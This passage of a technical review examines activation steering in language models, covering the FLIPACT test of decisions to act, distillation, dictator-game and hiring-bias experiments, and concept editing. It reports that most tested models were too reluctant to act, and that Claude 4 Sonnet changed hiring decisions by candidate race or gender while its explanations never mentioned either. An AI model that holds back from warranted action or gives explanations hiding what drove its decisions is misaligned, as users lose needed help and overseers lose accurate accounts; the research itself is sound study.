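In *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition*, Aparin and Gaintseva (2026) steered seven models towards truthfulness, positive sentiment or non-toxic text. One of their methods rotates each activation until its component along the vector is 0.7 of its length, which leaves a perpendicular component of 0.71. At this setting, the models became much worse at predicting ordinary text, as measured by perplexity. Making the steered activations 1.2 times longer improved perplexity about 1.8-fold and changed the results on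 the target behaviours by no more than about 2.5 percentage points. Aparin and Gaintseva suggest that strong steering at a fixed length leaves too little room for other information. This fits the derivation, but the evidence is indirect because they did not measure sensitivity to any variable in the prompt.

Taimeskhanov and colleagues proved that as the strength of the push grows without limit, normalisation makes the output depend only on the vector and not on the prompt. In that limit, b is zero for every variable. Weak pushes do far less damage. In the simplified model, the loss in predicting text grows with the square of the strength near zero, so halving a weak push removes about three quarters of the damage. In experiments on eleven language models, the loss also followed a U-shape around zero and levelled off at high strengths.

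Normalisation can also weaken the steering. *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025) reports that vectors trained at layers 23 and 24 of Qwen2.5-Math-7B worked less well than those at neighbouring layers. Inserting the vector just after the normalisation step at the start of layer 25 largely removed the problem.

### FLIPACT: deciding whether to act

FLIPACT, a test that Dong and colleagues published in October 2026, provides the most detailed evidence on whether constant steering moves the level alone. Each of its 1,880 questions describes a physical situation and a tool, and asks whether using the tool is a wise choice. The situation has a state s, with 0 as normal, and the tool changes the state by an amount m between −3 and +3. A rule then computes an evidence score

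ΔU = |s| − |s + m|

which is how much closer to normal the tool brings the situation. The correct answer is yes if the score is positive. A humidifier that adds two steps of moisture scores +2 in a very dry room (s = −2) and −2 in a dangerously wet one (s = 3). Language models annotated what each tool does, but the rule determined every answer.

For each model, Dong and colleagues fitted

log odds of yes = slope × (ΔU − τ)

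The slope, a, is the model's sensitivity to the evidence and corresponds to b in the interview equation. The crossing point, τ, is the score at which the fitted rate of yes answers is 50%, so a positive τ means the model is too reluctant to act. τ depends on the slope as well as the level. If the log odds at a score of zero are −1, τ is 2 with a slope of 0.5 and 1 with a slope of 1.

Across 44 open models, the slope behaved like an ability, in that it generally rose with size within a model family and predicted d′ on three of four other benchmarks about when to act. The crossing point was more specific to each model. Two releases of the same 24-billion-parameter Mistral model had crossing points of +2.18 and −1.10. With reasoning switched off, Dong and colleagues could determine the crossing point well for 21 models, and 18 of those were too reluctant.

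Those 21 models responded to whether a tool would make things worse, but hardly at all to how much it would help or harm, a pattern the fitted line obscures. Their median rate of yes answers was 13% to 17% for negative scores, 40% at zero, and 43% to 52% for positive scores.

### Steering the decision to act

Dong and colleagues found a steering vector by training a probe to predict each model's own yes and no answers on FLIPACT, so the vector represents the response rather than the evidence. They then added it while testing the models on When2Call, a benchmark in which a model decides whether to call a software tool. On 600 examples, half of which required a call, Mistral-24B's call rate rose from 37% to 55%, and its criterion c fell from +0.39 to −0.13. The call rates of the other four models in the main test rose by 2 to 5 percentage points.

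These results do not establish that steering left sensitivity unchanged, because Dong and colleagues considered only strengths that kept d′ within 25% of its original value. Within that margin, d′ did change. Mistral-24B's criterion ended closer to neutral, which would have raised accuracy on this balanced test if d′ had stayed the same, but accuracy fell by 3.2 points. The push was also about 0.9 times as long as the average activation (the strength of 64 divided by the square root of 5,120, the number of entries in Mistral-24B's activations). According to the derivation above, a push of that length could shrink b by about a quarter without changing d′.

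The vector's effect also varied between models. It moved 11 of 16 significantly towards acting, but only four passed every check. In those four, the shift grew steadily with the vector's strength and was at least three times as large as the shift from any of three control directions of the same length. At least half of the shift remained after Dong and colleagues removed the vector's components along directions for refusal, sycophancy and general engagement.

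Making a model readier to act helps only if it acts too rarely. Across five models and five benchmarks, steering towards acting lowered balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to cases for and against acting, in 12 of the 25 combinations. When Dong and colleagues used 50 labelled examples from each benchmark to choose the direction and strength of steering, balanced accuracy fell in only one combination.

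They also tried a simpler method, adding a constant to the answer token's score. It did as well as steering or better in 19 of the 20 combinations where it was possible. Because the constant changes only a, someone who wants a different output level and can read the answer's log odds may not need to steer.

### Training the shift into the weights

Distillation trains one model to reproduce the output probabilities of another. Dong and colleagues used it to train each of four models to match a steered copy of itself on half of FLIPACT, then tested the trained models without steering on the other half. They separately trained the same four models on the correct answers.

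| | Slope before | Slope, distilled | Slope, trained on answers | τ before | τ, distilled | τ, trained on answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.47 | 0.55 | 1.09 | +2.33 | −2.11 | −0.02 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.75 | 0.73 | 1.22 | +1.88 | +0.86 | +0.18 |
| gemma-3-12b | 0.36 | 0.35 | 1.56 | +2.17 | +0.30 | −0.41 |
| Mistral-24B | 0.59 | 0.42 | 1.16 | +3.47 | +0.19 | +0.08 |

Distillation moved the crossing point towards acting in all four models, by more than twice the standard error in three of them and by slightly less than that in gemma-3-12b. It did not change any slope significantly, and accuracy rose by one to five points. The shift was too large in Qwen3-8B, which acted too rarely before distillation and too often after it.

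For Qwen3.5-9B and gemma-3-12b, a statistical test limited any change in slope to 0.12 in either direction. For the other two models, the data could not rule out a larger change. Mistral-24B's slope fell by 0.17, more than a quarter of its original value, with a standard error of 0.10. Dong and colleagues also chose steered copies whose slope and d′ stayed close to the original, so the experiment shows that a large shift in level is possible with little change in sensitivity, but not that every strength would have this effect.

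Controls with random vectors strengthen that conclusion. A random vector of the same length as the steering vector moved the crossing point at most a fifth as far, but it also disturbed the answers much less. Dong and colleagues therefore scaled up two random vectors per model until each changed the difference between the yes and no scores as much as the steering vector did. Four of these eight vectors left the crossing point roughly where it was, and the other four made the model give the same answer to every question. None moved the model towards acting while keeping its sensitivity intact.

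The distilled models were also more inclined to act on six other benchmarks, which covered tool calls, requests for missing information and planning. The criterion, c, moved towards acting in all 23 combinations of model and benchmark that Dong and colleagues could score, and in every training run. The AUC changed by no more than about 0.01 on the five benchmarks where they could calculate it from the answers' probabilities. c fell by 0.55 to 1.97 on QuestBench, where the model must judge whether a problem contains enough information to solve it, but by only 0.04 to 0.07 on When2Call.

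Accuracy changed as expected from a shift in level. Balanced accuracy rose by up to six points where a model had been too reluctant to act, and mostly stayed about the same or fell by up to four points where it had been too ready to act. Mistral-24B lost almost ten points on one benchmark, though, because it already acted in nearly every case that called for it, so the shift could only add false alarms.

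### A preference for the word "yes"

Part of the apparent readiness to act was a tendency to answer "yes". Dong and colleagues tested this by reversing the question, for example by asking whether using the tool would be a mistake, so that "no" favoured acting. A model that had become readier to act should favour the tool more often under both wordings, whereas one that had only come to prefer "yes" should favour it less often under the reversed wording.

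After distillation, Qwen3-8B favoured using the tool 30 percentage points more often under the original wording and 11 points less often under the reversed wording. About 20 points of the original rise therefore came from a preference for "yes", and about 9 from a tendency to act regardless of the wording. In gemma-3-12b, reversing the wording reversed the whole shift.

The derivation predicts this for a vector with a component along w_yes − w_no, because such a vector raises the log odds of yes whatever the question. An experimenter who steers yes-or-no answers should therefore ask each question both ways. The experimenter should also do this with the original models, because in four of the 16 that Dong and colleagues tested with reversed questions, the reluctance to act was mostly a preference for "no".

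But the preference for "yes" does not explain the whole shift. Dong and colleagues also distilled two models from copies in which they had raised the score of "yes" by a constant. On the four benchmarks with yes-or-no answers, this moved the criterion at least as far as steering had. On the two where "yes" was not an answer, models distilled from steered copies moved further towards acting than these models did. The differences were small, at 0.025 to 0.074 in c, and in Qwen3-8B the preference for "yes" alone reproduced half to three quarters of the shift.

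### Training on correct answers

Training on the correct answers raised the slope by about 0.5 to 1.2 and accuracy by 17 to 24 percentage points, far more than distillation did. It also brought the crossing points close to zero, partly because the slopes were steeper. If the log odds at a score of zero had not changed, Qwen3-8B's new slope of 1.09 would have put its crossing point at about +1.0. The crossing point was actually −0.02, so the level rose as well.

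As a control, Dong and colleagues shuffled the answers among similar questions before training, and accuracy fell. The models therefore improved by learning the link between the situation and the answer, not from extra practice with the format.

The gain in sensitivity did not carry over to the other benchmarks, where d′ rose in some models and fell in others, and training on shuffled answers changed it by similar amounts. Dong and colleagues suggest that knowledge of how physical tools work adds little to decisions about software tools. Distillation, by contrast, left the slope almost unchanged but moved the level on every benchmark. A general tendency to say yes or to act can affect many tasks, but discriminating better on a task depends on what the model has learned about it.

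### Fear and unsafe buildings

In *FearCaut-Qwen*, Zhou (2026) tried to correct a model that too rarely rated earthquake-damaged buildings as unsafe. The model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, first describes the damage shown in photographs. It then uses this description, along with similar cases and inspection rules, to rate the building green, yellow or red. Without steering, it gave a red rating to only 10 of the 37 unsafe buildings in the test (27.0%) and to none of the other 28.

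Zhou built a steering vector by subtracting the average activation for photographs of emotionally neutral scenes from the average for frightening ones. The photographs were unrelated to the task, and an automatic filter had first removed images of disasters and damaged buildings. Adding the vector at half strength to three layers raised the share of unsafe buildings rated red to 75.7%, and subtracting it lowered the share to zero. Neither a happiness vector at the same strength nor a random vector of the same length had a significant effect.

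Adding the vector mainly changed the output level. The criterion fell from +1.354 to −0.161, and 10 of the 28 other buildings now also received a red rating. d′ fell from 1.521 to 1.028, so the model did not become better at recognising unsafe buildings.

The fall in d′ is much less certain than the fall in the criterion. The unsteered model produced no false alarms, which would make d′ infinite, so Zhou applied a standard correction that adds half a case to each count. With the same correction, a single false alarm would have lowered the unsteered d′ to about 1.03, almost exactly the steered value. The random vector lowered d′ even more, by 0.599, although it produced only two false alarms. Normalisation is an unlikely cause, because the vector added at each layer was only about 7% as long as the activation.

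Zhou also left the model unsteered and lowered the probability of red required for a red rating until there were 38 red ratings, the same number as with steering. This gave a d′ of 0.529, compared with 1.028 for steering. The difference could be chance, because with so few buildings each d′ has a standard error of about 0.3. If it is real, it appears to conflict with the finding by Dong and colleagues that adding a constant to the answer score works as well as steering.

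If the difference is real, it is probably because Zhou's model writes a description before it rates the building. Steering only while the model wrote the description produced 94.4% of the increase in red ratings among unsafe buildings, and steering only the final rating, with the original description in place, produced 5.6%. The vector therefore acted mostly by changing the text the model later read, so the equal shift from the derivation need not carry over to the ratings. Adding and subtracting the vector both made the described damage more severe on average, but moved the final ratings in opposite directions.

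The test set also limits how precisely Zhou could measure the main effect. The 95% interval for the increase in red ratings among unsafe buildings runs from 31 to 67 percentage points. This establishes a large shift in level, but the data come from one model and 65 buildings, and Zhou tested only one random vector at the strength used for the main result.

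## A test case: the effect of gender in a dictator game

If a constant vector mainly moves the output level, it should be a poor tool for changing how much a model's choices depend on gender. Ma used one for that purpose in *Computational Basis of Large Language Models' Decision Making in Social Simulation* (Sociological Methodology, 2026). The experiment used the dictator game, in which one player decides how to share money with another, who has no say. People give away about 28% on average, according to a meta-study cited in *Benevolent Dictators?* (2025).

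In Ma's version, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct plays the dictator. Both players start with $20, and the dictator has another $20 to divide, so giving $10 leaves them equal. Each prompt states the dictator's gender and age (from 20 to 60), whether the players will meet afterwards, and whether the dictator can take money from the other player as well as give it. Ma drew all four variables at random in 1,000 trials and then asked the model to calculate both players' final amounts. The analysis includes only the 571 trials in which the model calculated correctly. The model gave $10 in 371 of these and nothing in the other 200, so a logistic regression can estimate how each variable changes the log odds of giving.

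| Variable | Coefficient | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| "Give" framing rather than "take" | 1.059 | 0.696 to 1.423 |
| Players will meet | 0.815 | 0.439 to 1.192 |
| Female rather than male | 0.211 | −0.153 to 0.575 |
| Age, per year | 0.001 | −0.015 to 0.017 |

The gender coefficient corresponds to b in the interview equation. Its value is 0.211, which means a female dictator's odds of giving are 1.24 times a male dictator's. The coefficient's interval includes zero, however, so the baseline does not establish that gender matters.

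### Building the vector

Ma built a separate steering vector for each layer, in four steps. Here h is the activation, and a bar marks an average over trials.

1. Take the difference of means for gender, v_G = h̄(female) − h̄(male), and likewise for framing, future meeting and age.
2. Remove from the gender vector whatever it shares with each of the other variables' vectors. For one other variable Z, this is v_G|Z = v_G − (v_G · v_Z / |v_Z|²) v_Z.
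3. Do the same for the decision: v_D = h̄(gives $10) − h̄(gives nothing).
4. Keep only the part of the purified gender vector that lies along the decision vector: p = (v_G|others · v_D / |v_D|²) v_D.

The intervention is then h ← h + αp. Ma applied it at 31 layers, one at a time, with 61 values of α from −30 to 30. For each of the 1,891 combinations, Ma ran 1,000 new trials and a new regression.

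Ma injected the projection p instead of the whole gender vector to avoid side effects on style or reasoning. But the fraction in step 4 is a number, so p points along the decision vector. The same procedure applied to age or framing would produce a vector along the same line, differing in length and perhaps sign. In effect, Ma steered along a response direction and used gender to set the length. Every dictator, male or female, received the same push, so if the readout is linear, steering should change how often the model gives but not the gender coefficient.

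The push was probably also very weak, and even a strength of 30 may hardly move the model. The framing vector and the decision vector point in almost the same direction, with a cosine close to 1, so removing the framing component from the gender vector also removes almost all of its decision component. If that cosine is 0.99, for example, a vector at right angles to framing can have a cosine of at most 0.14 with the decision vector. In Ma's plots, the dot product with the decision vector reaches about 10 for framing but stays within about 0.01 of zero for the purified gender vector, which Ma calls "miniscule".

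The two vectors may be so similar because the model gave more often under the "give" framing. The average activation over trials with a transfer then reflects that framing more, so the decision vector partly measures framing.

### Ma's results and reading

The gender coefficient differed significantly from zero in 320 of the 1,891 manipulations (16.9%). It was positive in 315 of these, ranging from 0.32 to 0.66. Many of the positive values came from negative strengths, which should have steered away from "female". The correlation between strength and coefficient was below 0.05 in absolute value. In 284 of the 320 manipulations, the other variables' coefficients did not change significantly.

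Ma had expected a clear positive correlation and suggests that the model's representations interact in ways the method does not capture. Ma still concludes that many of the manipulations changed the influence of gender, mostly without affecting other variables. Ma adds that a researcher can choose a manipulation that produces the desired effect size, because the significant coefficients cover a continuous range.

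### What an unsteered model would produce

A simpler explanation is that steering did not change the gender coefficient, so the 1,891 results are repeated measurements of one unchanged model. The following calculation, which is not Ma's, tests whether such measurements could produce the same pattern.

Ma describes one manipulation in detail. Its gender coefficient is 0.16, with a p-value of 0.34, which implies a standard error of about 0.17. Suppose that every run has this standard error and the same true coefficient, and that the estimates are independent and normally distributed. An estimate is then significant if it is above 0.33 or below −0.33.

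| True coefficient | Runs that are significant | Share of those that are positive |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 50% |
| 0.10 | 9% | 94% |
| 0.17 | 17% | 99% |
| 0.20 | 22% | over 99% |
| Ma's 1,891 runs | 16.9% | 98.4% |

If the true coefficient were 0.17 to 0.20, close to the baseline estimate, 17% to 22% of the runs would therefore be significant, nearly all of them with positive coefficients. The lowest significant positive coefficient would be about 0.33, and Ma's lowest was 0.32.

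The weak correlation fits too. If the coefficients have a standard deviation of 0.17, a correlation of 0.05 means that moving the strength from −30 to 30 changes the gender coefficient by about 0.03. Allowing for sampling error, the change could be as large as about 0.06. This is an average over layers, so opposite effects at different layers could cancel out.

Two other statistics vary only as much as chance predicts. On average, 615 trials per manipulation passed the arithmetic check, with a standard deviation of 15.33. If every trial had the same 61.5% chance of passing, the standard deviation would be 15.4. The regression's pseudo-R², a measure of how well the four variables predict giving, averaged 0.050 with a standard deviation of 0.015. Sampling error alone would produce a standard deviation of about 0.015, assuming the share of trials with a transfer stayed near the baseline's 65%.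 If the layer or strength had mattered much, both statistics should have varied more.

The baseline run is harder to explain. Only 571 of its trials passed the check, 2.9 standard deviations below the average for the steered runs, and its pseudo-R² was higher, at 0.077. Ma attributes both differences to steering, which might make the model's decisions clearer. But adding a vector and subtracting it should not have the same effect. The baseline may have been an unusual sample, or it may have differed from the steered runs in some other way, since Ma released separate scripts for the two. Comparing the baseline with the 31 runs at strength zero could settle this, because those runs used the steering set-up without any steering.

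The lowest gender coefficient also fits the simple explanation less well. The colour scale in Ma's plot extends to about −0.53, and 1,891 runs of an unchanged model would have roughly a 5% chance of producing a value that low.

Ma's evidence that the other variables stayed the same has a different weakness, which is that Ma used a much stricter test of change for them than for gender. Ma counted a gender coefficient as affected if it differed from zero, but counted another variable's coefficient only if its 95% interval lay entirely outside the baseline interval. Under the stricter test, a steered gender coefficient would have to exceed about 0.91, and none of the 315 positive ones did. The 284 manipulations therefore do not show that steering changed the effect of gender but not the effects of the other variables.

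One variable, whether the players would meet, did often fail the stricter test. Ma relates this to human studies in which women's generosity depends more on social distance than men's does. However, nearly all the steered runs had a lower coefficient for meeting than the baseline's 0.815, whichever way the vector pointed, which is another sign that the baseline run was unusual.

### Selecting one manipulation from many

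If the runs differ only by chance, selecting a manipulation by its coefficient means selecting a lucky sample. Suppose a researcher wants a strong gender effect and picks the run with a coefficient of 0.66. If the true coefficient is 0.17, new trials at the same layer and strength would give 0.17 on average, and 95% of repeats of the same size would fall between −0.16 and 0.50. The same problem arises whenever someone searches over layers and strengths and reports the best result. Selecting the setting on one set of trials and estimating its effect on another would fix this.

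A replication on fresh trials could decide between the two readings. A researcher would pick a setting with a reported coefficient of about 0.5, then run 5,000 new trials with steering and 5,000 without, using the same program for both. If about 61.5% of the trials pass the check, the test would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.3 between the two gender coefficients. A steered coefficient near 0.5 and an unsteered one near 0.2 would support Ma's claim, at least for that setting, and would mean that the later layers do not respond as a linear readout would. If both are near 0.2, selection explains the original result. Repeating the test at several settings, including one with a negative coefficient, would show whether the answer generalizes. Ten such tests would need about 100,000 trials, compared with the 1.9 million that Ma ran.

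To check whether the gender coefficient really differs between manipulations, Ma could randomly split the existing trials of each manipulation into two halves and estimate the coefficient in each half. The two sets of coefficients should be positively correlated across manipulations if the manipulations differ, and uncorrelated otherwise.

### Other vectors do change how much the model gives

Steering can work in this game and this model, despite Ma's null result. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) also used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct in *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models*. They compared the model's activations when the prompt called it a "generous" or a "selfish" decision maker, and built a vector from the internal features that differed most consistently. Without steering, the model gave away 46.4% of its money. Adding the vector moved its choices towards an equal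 split, and subtracting it moved them towards giving nothing.

The vector also worked in a trust game, in which an investor sends money that is tripled and hopes to get some back. Adding the vector raised the average investment from 16.4% to 43.2%, and subtracting it lowered the average to 2.8%. Answers to three arithmetic puzzles barely changed, so the vector does not simply make the model give larger numbers.

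*Persona Vectors in Games* (2026) reports a similar shift. An altruism vector raised the average gift in a dictator game from $15 to as much as $55 out of $100. Steering in the opposite direction was less reliable, and beyond a certain strength it made the model offer more.

These are changes in output level, not measurements of how much weight the model gave to, say, the other player's benefit.

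### Estimating the weights behind a choice

Economists estimate such weights from choices. Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026), in *What Do LLMs Want?*, a working paper from the US Federal Reserve, did this for open models with 7 billion parameters or more. In their dictator game, the model offers a share p of a pot, and if the other player refuses, the dictator keeps everything. They assume that the value of an offer to the model is

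v(p) = (1 − p) − g · max(1 − 2p, 0) − e · max(2p − 1, 0)

The first term is the share the dictator keeps. The weight g measures aversion to having more than the other player, and e measures aversion to having less. Cook and colleagues call these weights α and β. The probability of each offer is proportional to exp(v(p)/λ), where λ measures how random the choices are. The log odds of offering p instead of q are therefore (v(p) − v(q))/λ.

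In this equation, a weight divided by λ is a sensitivity, meaning how much the log odds change when inequality changes and the dictator's own share stays the same. A model prefers an equal split to keeping everything when g is above 0.5, and the reverse when g is below 0.5. Converted from the logarithms in the paper, the estimates of g are between 1.5 and 3.7 for eight of nine models, and 0.17 for Llama 4 Maverick. The estimates of e are between 1.1 and 3.3. Cook and colleagues compare these with 0.42 and 0.49 in people, and conclude that most of the models are more averse to inequality than people are. They could not estimate weights for a tenth model, Gemma 3, because it always offered nothing.

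The comparison with people is less secure than it looks, because the dictator's share and the inequality cannot vary separately in this game. Below an equal split, every extra dollar offered costs the dictator one dollar and narrows the gap by two. The value of an offer can be rewritten as

v(p) = ½ + (½ − g) · max(1 − 2p, 0) − (½ + e) · max(2p − 1, 0)

The offers determine only two quantities, (½ − g)/λ and (½ + e)/λ, which are not enough to identify the three unknowns g, e and λ. For example, weights of g = 1 and e = 1 with λ = 0.3 predict exactly the same offers as g = 1.5 and e = 2.5 with λ = 0.6. Under the published equations, the data can show whether g is above or below 0.5, but not how large it is.

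### Prompts, personas and control vectors

Cook and colleagues tried three ways of changing the models' offers. Rewording the game had large effects. Phi 4 offered about half the pot in the original game but about 16% and 6% in two versions about a landlord lowering the rent. Mistral Small 3.2 offered about 6% when it advised the dictator and 51% when it played the dictator. But the adviser's prompt also included a reminder that the dictator wants as many points as possible, so the role alone may not explain the difference.

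Personas had little effect on most models' offers. Cook and colleagues gave each model 60 fictional identities, with details such as age, job and education. Differences between these personas explained about 65% of the variation in Gemma 3's offers, but less than 6% in each of the other six models in that test.

Their control vectors are another form of constant steering. They calculated the difference in activations between prompts that described a "rationally optimizing" agent and prompts that described a "fair and equitable" one, then added this difference to the model's activations at varying strengths. Steering towards rationality moved offers towards zero and steering towards fairness moved them towards an even split, though Gemma 3 made fairer offers only at extreme strengths.

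Cook and colleagues interpret these shifts as changes in aversion to inequality, but they did not re-estimate g and e under steering. Even if they had, the estimates could not have distinguished a changed weight from a general preference for smaller offers. If a vector subtracts c · p from the log odds of every offer p, the offers change exactly as if g had fallen by λc/2 and e had risen by the same amount. A change in the estimated weights in this game would therefore not show that the model's sensitivity to inequality had changed.

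Changing the price of giving would distinguish a weaker aversion to inequality from a preference for smaller numbers. Zhang and colleagues also ran games in which the other player received $0.25 or $4 for each dollar given up. With $100 to divide, the players end up with equal amounts if the model gives up $80 in the first game and $20 in the second. A model with a strong aversion to inequality should therefore give up much more when the multiplier is 0.25. A preference for smaller numbers would lower both amounts, whereas a weaker aversion to inequality would also bring them closer together. Zhang and colleagues found that steering moved giving in the expected direction in these games. To show that steering changed sensitivity, they would also need to show that the difference between the two amounts changed (the αx term, with the multiplier as x) while both stayed well above zero.

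### Patience or reluctance to accept

The same ambiguity affects a second experiment by Cook and colleagues, on patience. The model plays a job seeker who can accept a permanent wage or collect unemployment benefits and wait for another offer. They calculated a discount factor, the value of a dollar in the next period relative to a dollar now, from the lowest wage the model accepts. Most models averaged between 0.2 and 0.8. A control vector for risk tolerance moved Phi 4's discount factor over a wide range, up to about 0.85, but had no effect on Gemma 3's.

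The lowest acceptable wage is a crossing point, like τ in the FLIPACT test. A vector that only made the model more reluctant to say yes would raise this wage and therefore the calculated patience. Showing that steering changed the weight on future income would also require showing that it changed how the wage responds to facts that make the future more or less valuable.

One such fact is the chance that the game ends in any period, because a higher chance makes waiting less worthwhile. Even without steering, the lowest acceptable wage did not respond significantly to this chance in seven of eight models. In the eighth, OLMo 2, the wage rose as the chance increased, when it should have fallen. The estimated discount factors also varied widely within the same model and prompt, with standard deviations of 0.2 to 0.3 in nearly all models, so they are weak evidence of a stable weight on the future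 that steering could change.

Estimated weights can also depend on the wording of the task. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (Buchanan and Foster, 2026) estimated attitudes to risk from the token scores of twelve models choosing investments. All the models were risk-averse, but their estimated preferences changed between prompts that should have been equivalent. The relative odds of two options also depended on which other options were available, which the standard choice equation rules out. Buchanan and Foster could still train a model towards a chosen attitude to risk. Anyone who claims that steering has changed a weight should therefore estimate it with and without steering under several wordings, and check that the change is larger than the differences between wordings.

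## Rescaling or removing the variable's direction

Constant steering moves every applicant the same distance, so it cannot bring men and women closer together. Rescaling moves each applicant by an amount that depends on where the activation already lies:

h′ = h + (k − 1)(u · (h − m))u

Here u is a unit vector in the variable's direction, and m is the midpoint between the two groups' average activations. The dot product u · (h − m) measures how far an activation h lies from the midpoint along u. The edit multiplies this distance by k and leaves the rest of the activation unchanged.

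Suppose the projection u · h is 3 for men and 7 for women with the same résumé, so the midpoint is 5. If each unit along u adds 0.1 to the log odds of an interview, the direction contributes 0.3 for men and 0.7 for women, a gap of 0.4.

| Edit | Men's projection | Women's projection | Gap in log odds | Average contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| k = 2 (amplified) | 1 | 9 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| k = 1 (unedited) | 3 | 7 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
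| k = 0.5 (weakened) | 4 | 6 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| k = 0 (removed) | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| k = −1 (reversed) | 7 | 3 | −0.4 | 0.5 |
| Projection set to zero | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the steering strength is defined as k − 1, the regression with the interaction term has β2 = 0 and β3 = 0.4. With a linear readout, rescaling therefore changes the sensitivity but not the output level.

The last row shows what researchers usually call ablation, which subtracts the whole projection. It closes the gap as completely as k = 0 does, but it also lowers everyone's log odds by 0.5, which would reduce an interview rate of 45% to 33%. Affine concept editing avoids this drop by setting the projection to the midpoint. The audit by Cyberey and colleagues amounts to affine concept editing followed by constant steering.

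A badly placed midpoint changes the level but not the effect on the gap. Using a midpoint of 9 instead of 5 would raise everyone's log odds by 0.4 when the direction is removed and by 0.2 when it is halved, but the gap would shrink by the same amount. Groups of unequal size cause a related problem. If 80% of applicants are men, the average projection is 3.8, and moving everyone to 5 raises the average log odds by 0.12. Measuring from 3.8 would keep that average constant but lower a by 0.12, because a weights both groups equally.

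### When one direction is not enough

Suppose gender also moves the activation along a second direction, at right angles to u. Men are at −1 and women at +1 around its midpoint, and the readout weight is again 0.1. The total gap is now 0.6, and rescaling along u alone changes it to

gap = 0.4k + 0.2

Removing u leaves a gap of 0.2, a third of the original. The experimenter could close the remaining gap by setting k to −0.5, but this works only if two contributions cancel, and their proportions may change when a prompt reveals gender in another way.

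If the experimenter had calculated u from counterfactual pairs for this task, the difference of means would have combined both directions, and a single edit just before the readout would have closed the average gap. Some of the gap remains when u comes from other texts, or when different clues to gender, such as a hobby or a women's college, produce different directions. Some can also remain when later layers recompute gender from tokens that the edit did not reach.

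### Removing race and gender from hiring decisions

Karvonen and Marks tested affine concept editing on 111 real IT résumés, changing the names and pronouns to signal race and gender. The model had to decide whether to interview each candidate, and every prompt included one of four warnings against discrimination. With short prompts, the warnings kept average race gaps to about two percentage points or less in four open models.

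Karvonen and Marks then added details that an employer might include, such as the company's name, the job's location and text from Meta's careers page. The gaps returned, reaching an average of almost 12 points in Mistral Small 24B, and 15 points with one of the warnings. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash developed race gaps of 6 to 9 points in the same setting. The significant gaps favoured Black over White candidates and women over men, even after Karvonen and Marks deleted the passages about diversity from Meta's text.

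The models' written reasoning did not reveal this dependence, which showed up only in the counterfactual pairs. Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision on 63 résumés when the name changed, and none of its explanations mentioned race or gender.

The edit has four steps:

1. Run the model on synthetic prompts from an earlier discrimination study, and average the activations for each group at each layer, over all tokens.
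2. Subtract one group's average from the other's, divide each entry by its standard deviation, and scale the result to length 1. This gives u.
3. Project both averages onto u and find the midpoint.
4. While the model reads the real résumés, set the projections onto the race and gender directions to their midpoints, at every layer and token.

The division in the second step, which Karvonen and Marks call whitening, gives less weight to entries that vary widely. It reduced the damage to the Gemma-3 models' general abilities. In preliminary tests, setting the projections to zero instead of to the midpoint left Gemma-3 models unable to give valid answers, although it worked for Gemma-2 27B and Mistral.

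The table gives the results for the prompts with Meta's text, averaged over the four warnings. A positive gap means the model favours Black candidates. MMLU is a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects.

| Model | Race gap before (points) | Race gap after (points) | Accepted before | Accepted after | MMLU change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 11.6 | −0.6 | 39.7% | 32.9% | −0.10 |
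| Gemma-3 12B | 10.3 | 0.2 | 53.5% | 67.0% | −3.71 |
| Gemma-3 27B | 3.8 | 0.5 | 83.1% | 86.7% | −1.11 |
| Gemma-2 27B | 2.1 | −0.5 | 79.6% | 79.3% | −0.48 |

The realistic settings also included General Motors' text and an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Across all of these settings, the edit reduced average gaps to typically under 1 point and always under 2.5. The reduction is large and consistent, especially given that the directions came from synthetic prompts that looked nothing like the test.

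Gaps in opposite directions cancel in the averages, so individual gaps can be larger. With one of the warnings, the edited Gemma-3 12B still accepted women 5.4 percentage points more often than men. This is the largest of 80 such gaps, each based on about 222 pairs, so chance may have contributed to it.

The edit's effect on the level is a more serious limitation. Karvonen and Marks report that the edit changed mean acceptance rates by at most 1.8 points on the short prompts, where there was little bias to remove. With Meta's text, the changes ranged from −6.8 to +13.5 points. Karvonen and Marks attribute these mainly to the correction of bias, but that cannot fully explain the result for Gemma-3 12B. Before the edit, this model accepted 48% of White and 59% of Black candidates. Closing the gap at the midpoint would have brought both rates to about 53%, but both rose to 67%. The edit therefore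 removed the sensitivity to race but also raised the level by almost 0.6 in log odds. In Mistral, the rate for White candidates hardly changed, while the rate for Black candidates fell from 46% to 33%.

A misplaced midpoint could cause such shifts. The midpoints came from the synthetic prompts, and activations from real résumés with a page of company text may lie elsewhere along the same direction. An experimenter can check this by projecting those activations onto u, and can recalculate the midpoint from them if necessary. Nobody has tested whether recalculating it would have kept Gemma-3 12B's acceptance rate stable.

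When editing race and gender together, Karvonen and Marks subtract both deviations from the same original activation, which causes a problem if the two directions overlap. Suppose the cosine between the directions is 0.2 and two candidates differ only along the race direction. After the edit, they differ along the gender direction by a fifth of the original difference, with the opposite sign. *Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs* (2026) describes a method that avoids this. The experimenter writes the activation as a weighted sum of the concept directions plus a remainder, changes the chosen weights, and adds everything up again. Changing one weight leaves the others as they were, and setting both weights to neutral values removes both differences completely.

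### The college test

Karvonen and Marks also removed the names and added membership of a college's alumni network to each résumé. Howard and Morehouse, both historically Black institutions, signalled a Black candidate, while Georgetown and Emory signalled a White one. Before the edit, all four models favoured Howard and Morehouse graduates, by 2 to 8 points on average. Afterwards, the average gaps were 0.3 to 2.2 points.

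A college also signals prestige and location, so the original gaps may not have been about race. But the edit used race directions from a different dataset and probably would not have closed a gap unrelated to race. This is the best evidence that the direction captures more than names. The largest remaining gap, in Gemma-3 12B, had reversed to favour Georgetown and Emory with all four warnings, which could reflect overcorrection or a real preference for those colleges.

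As of December 2026, no one seems to have independently replicated the edit. Karvonen and Marks tested it with only two racial groups and two genders, and without detailed job descriptions, so its performance in an actual hiring system is unknown.

### What linear erasure guarantees

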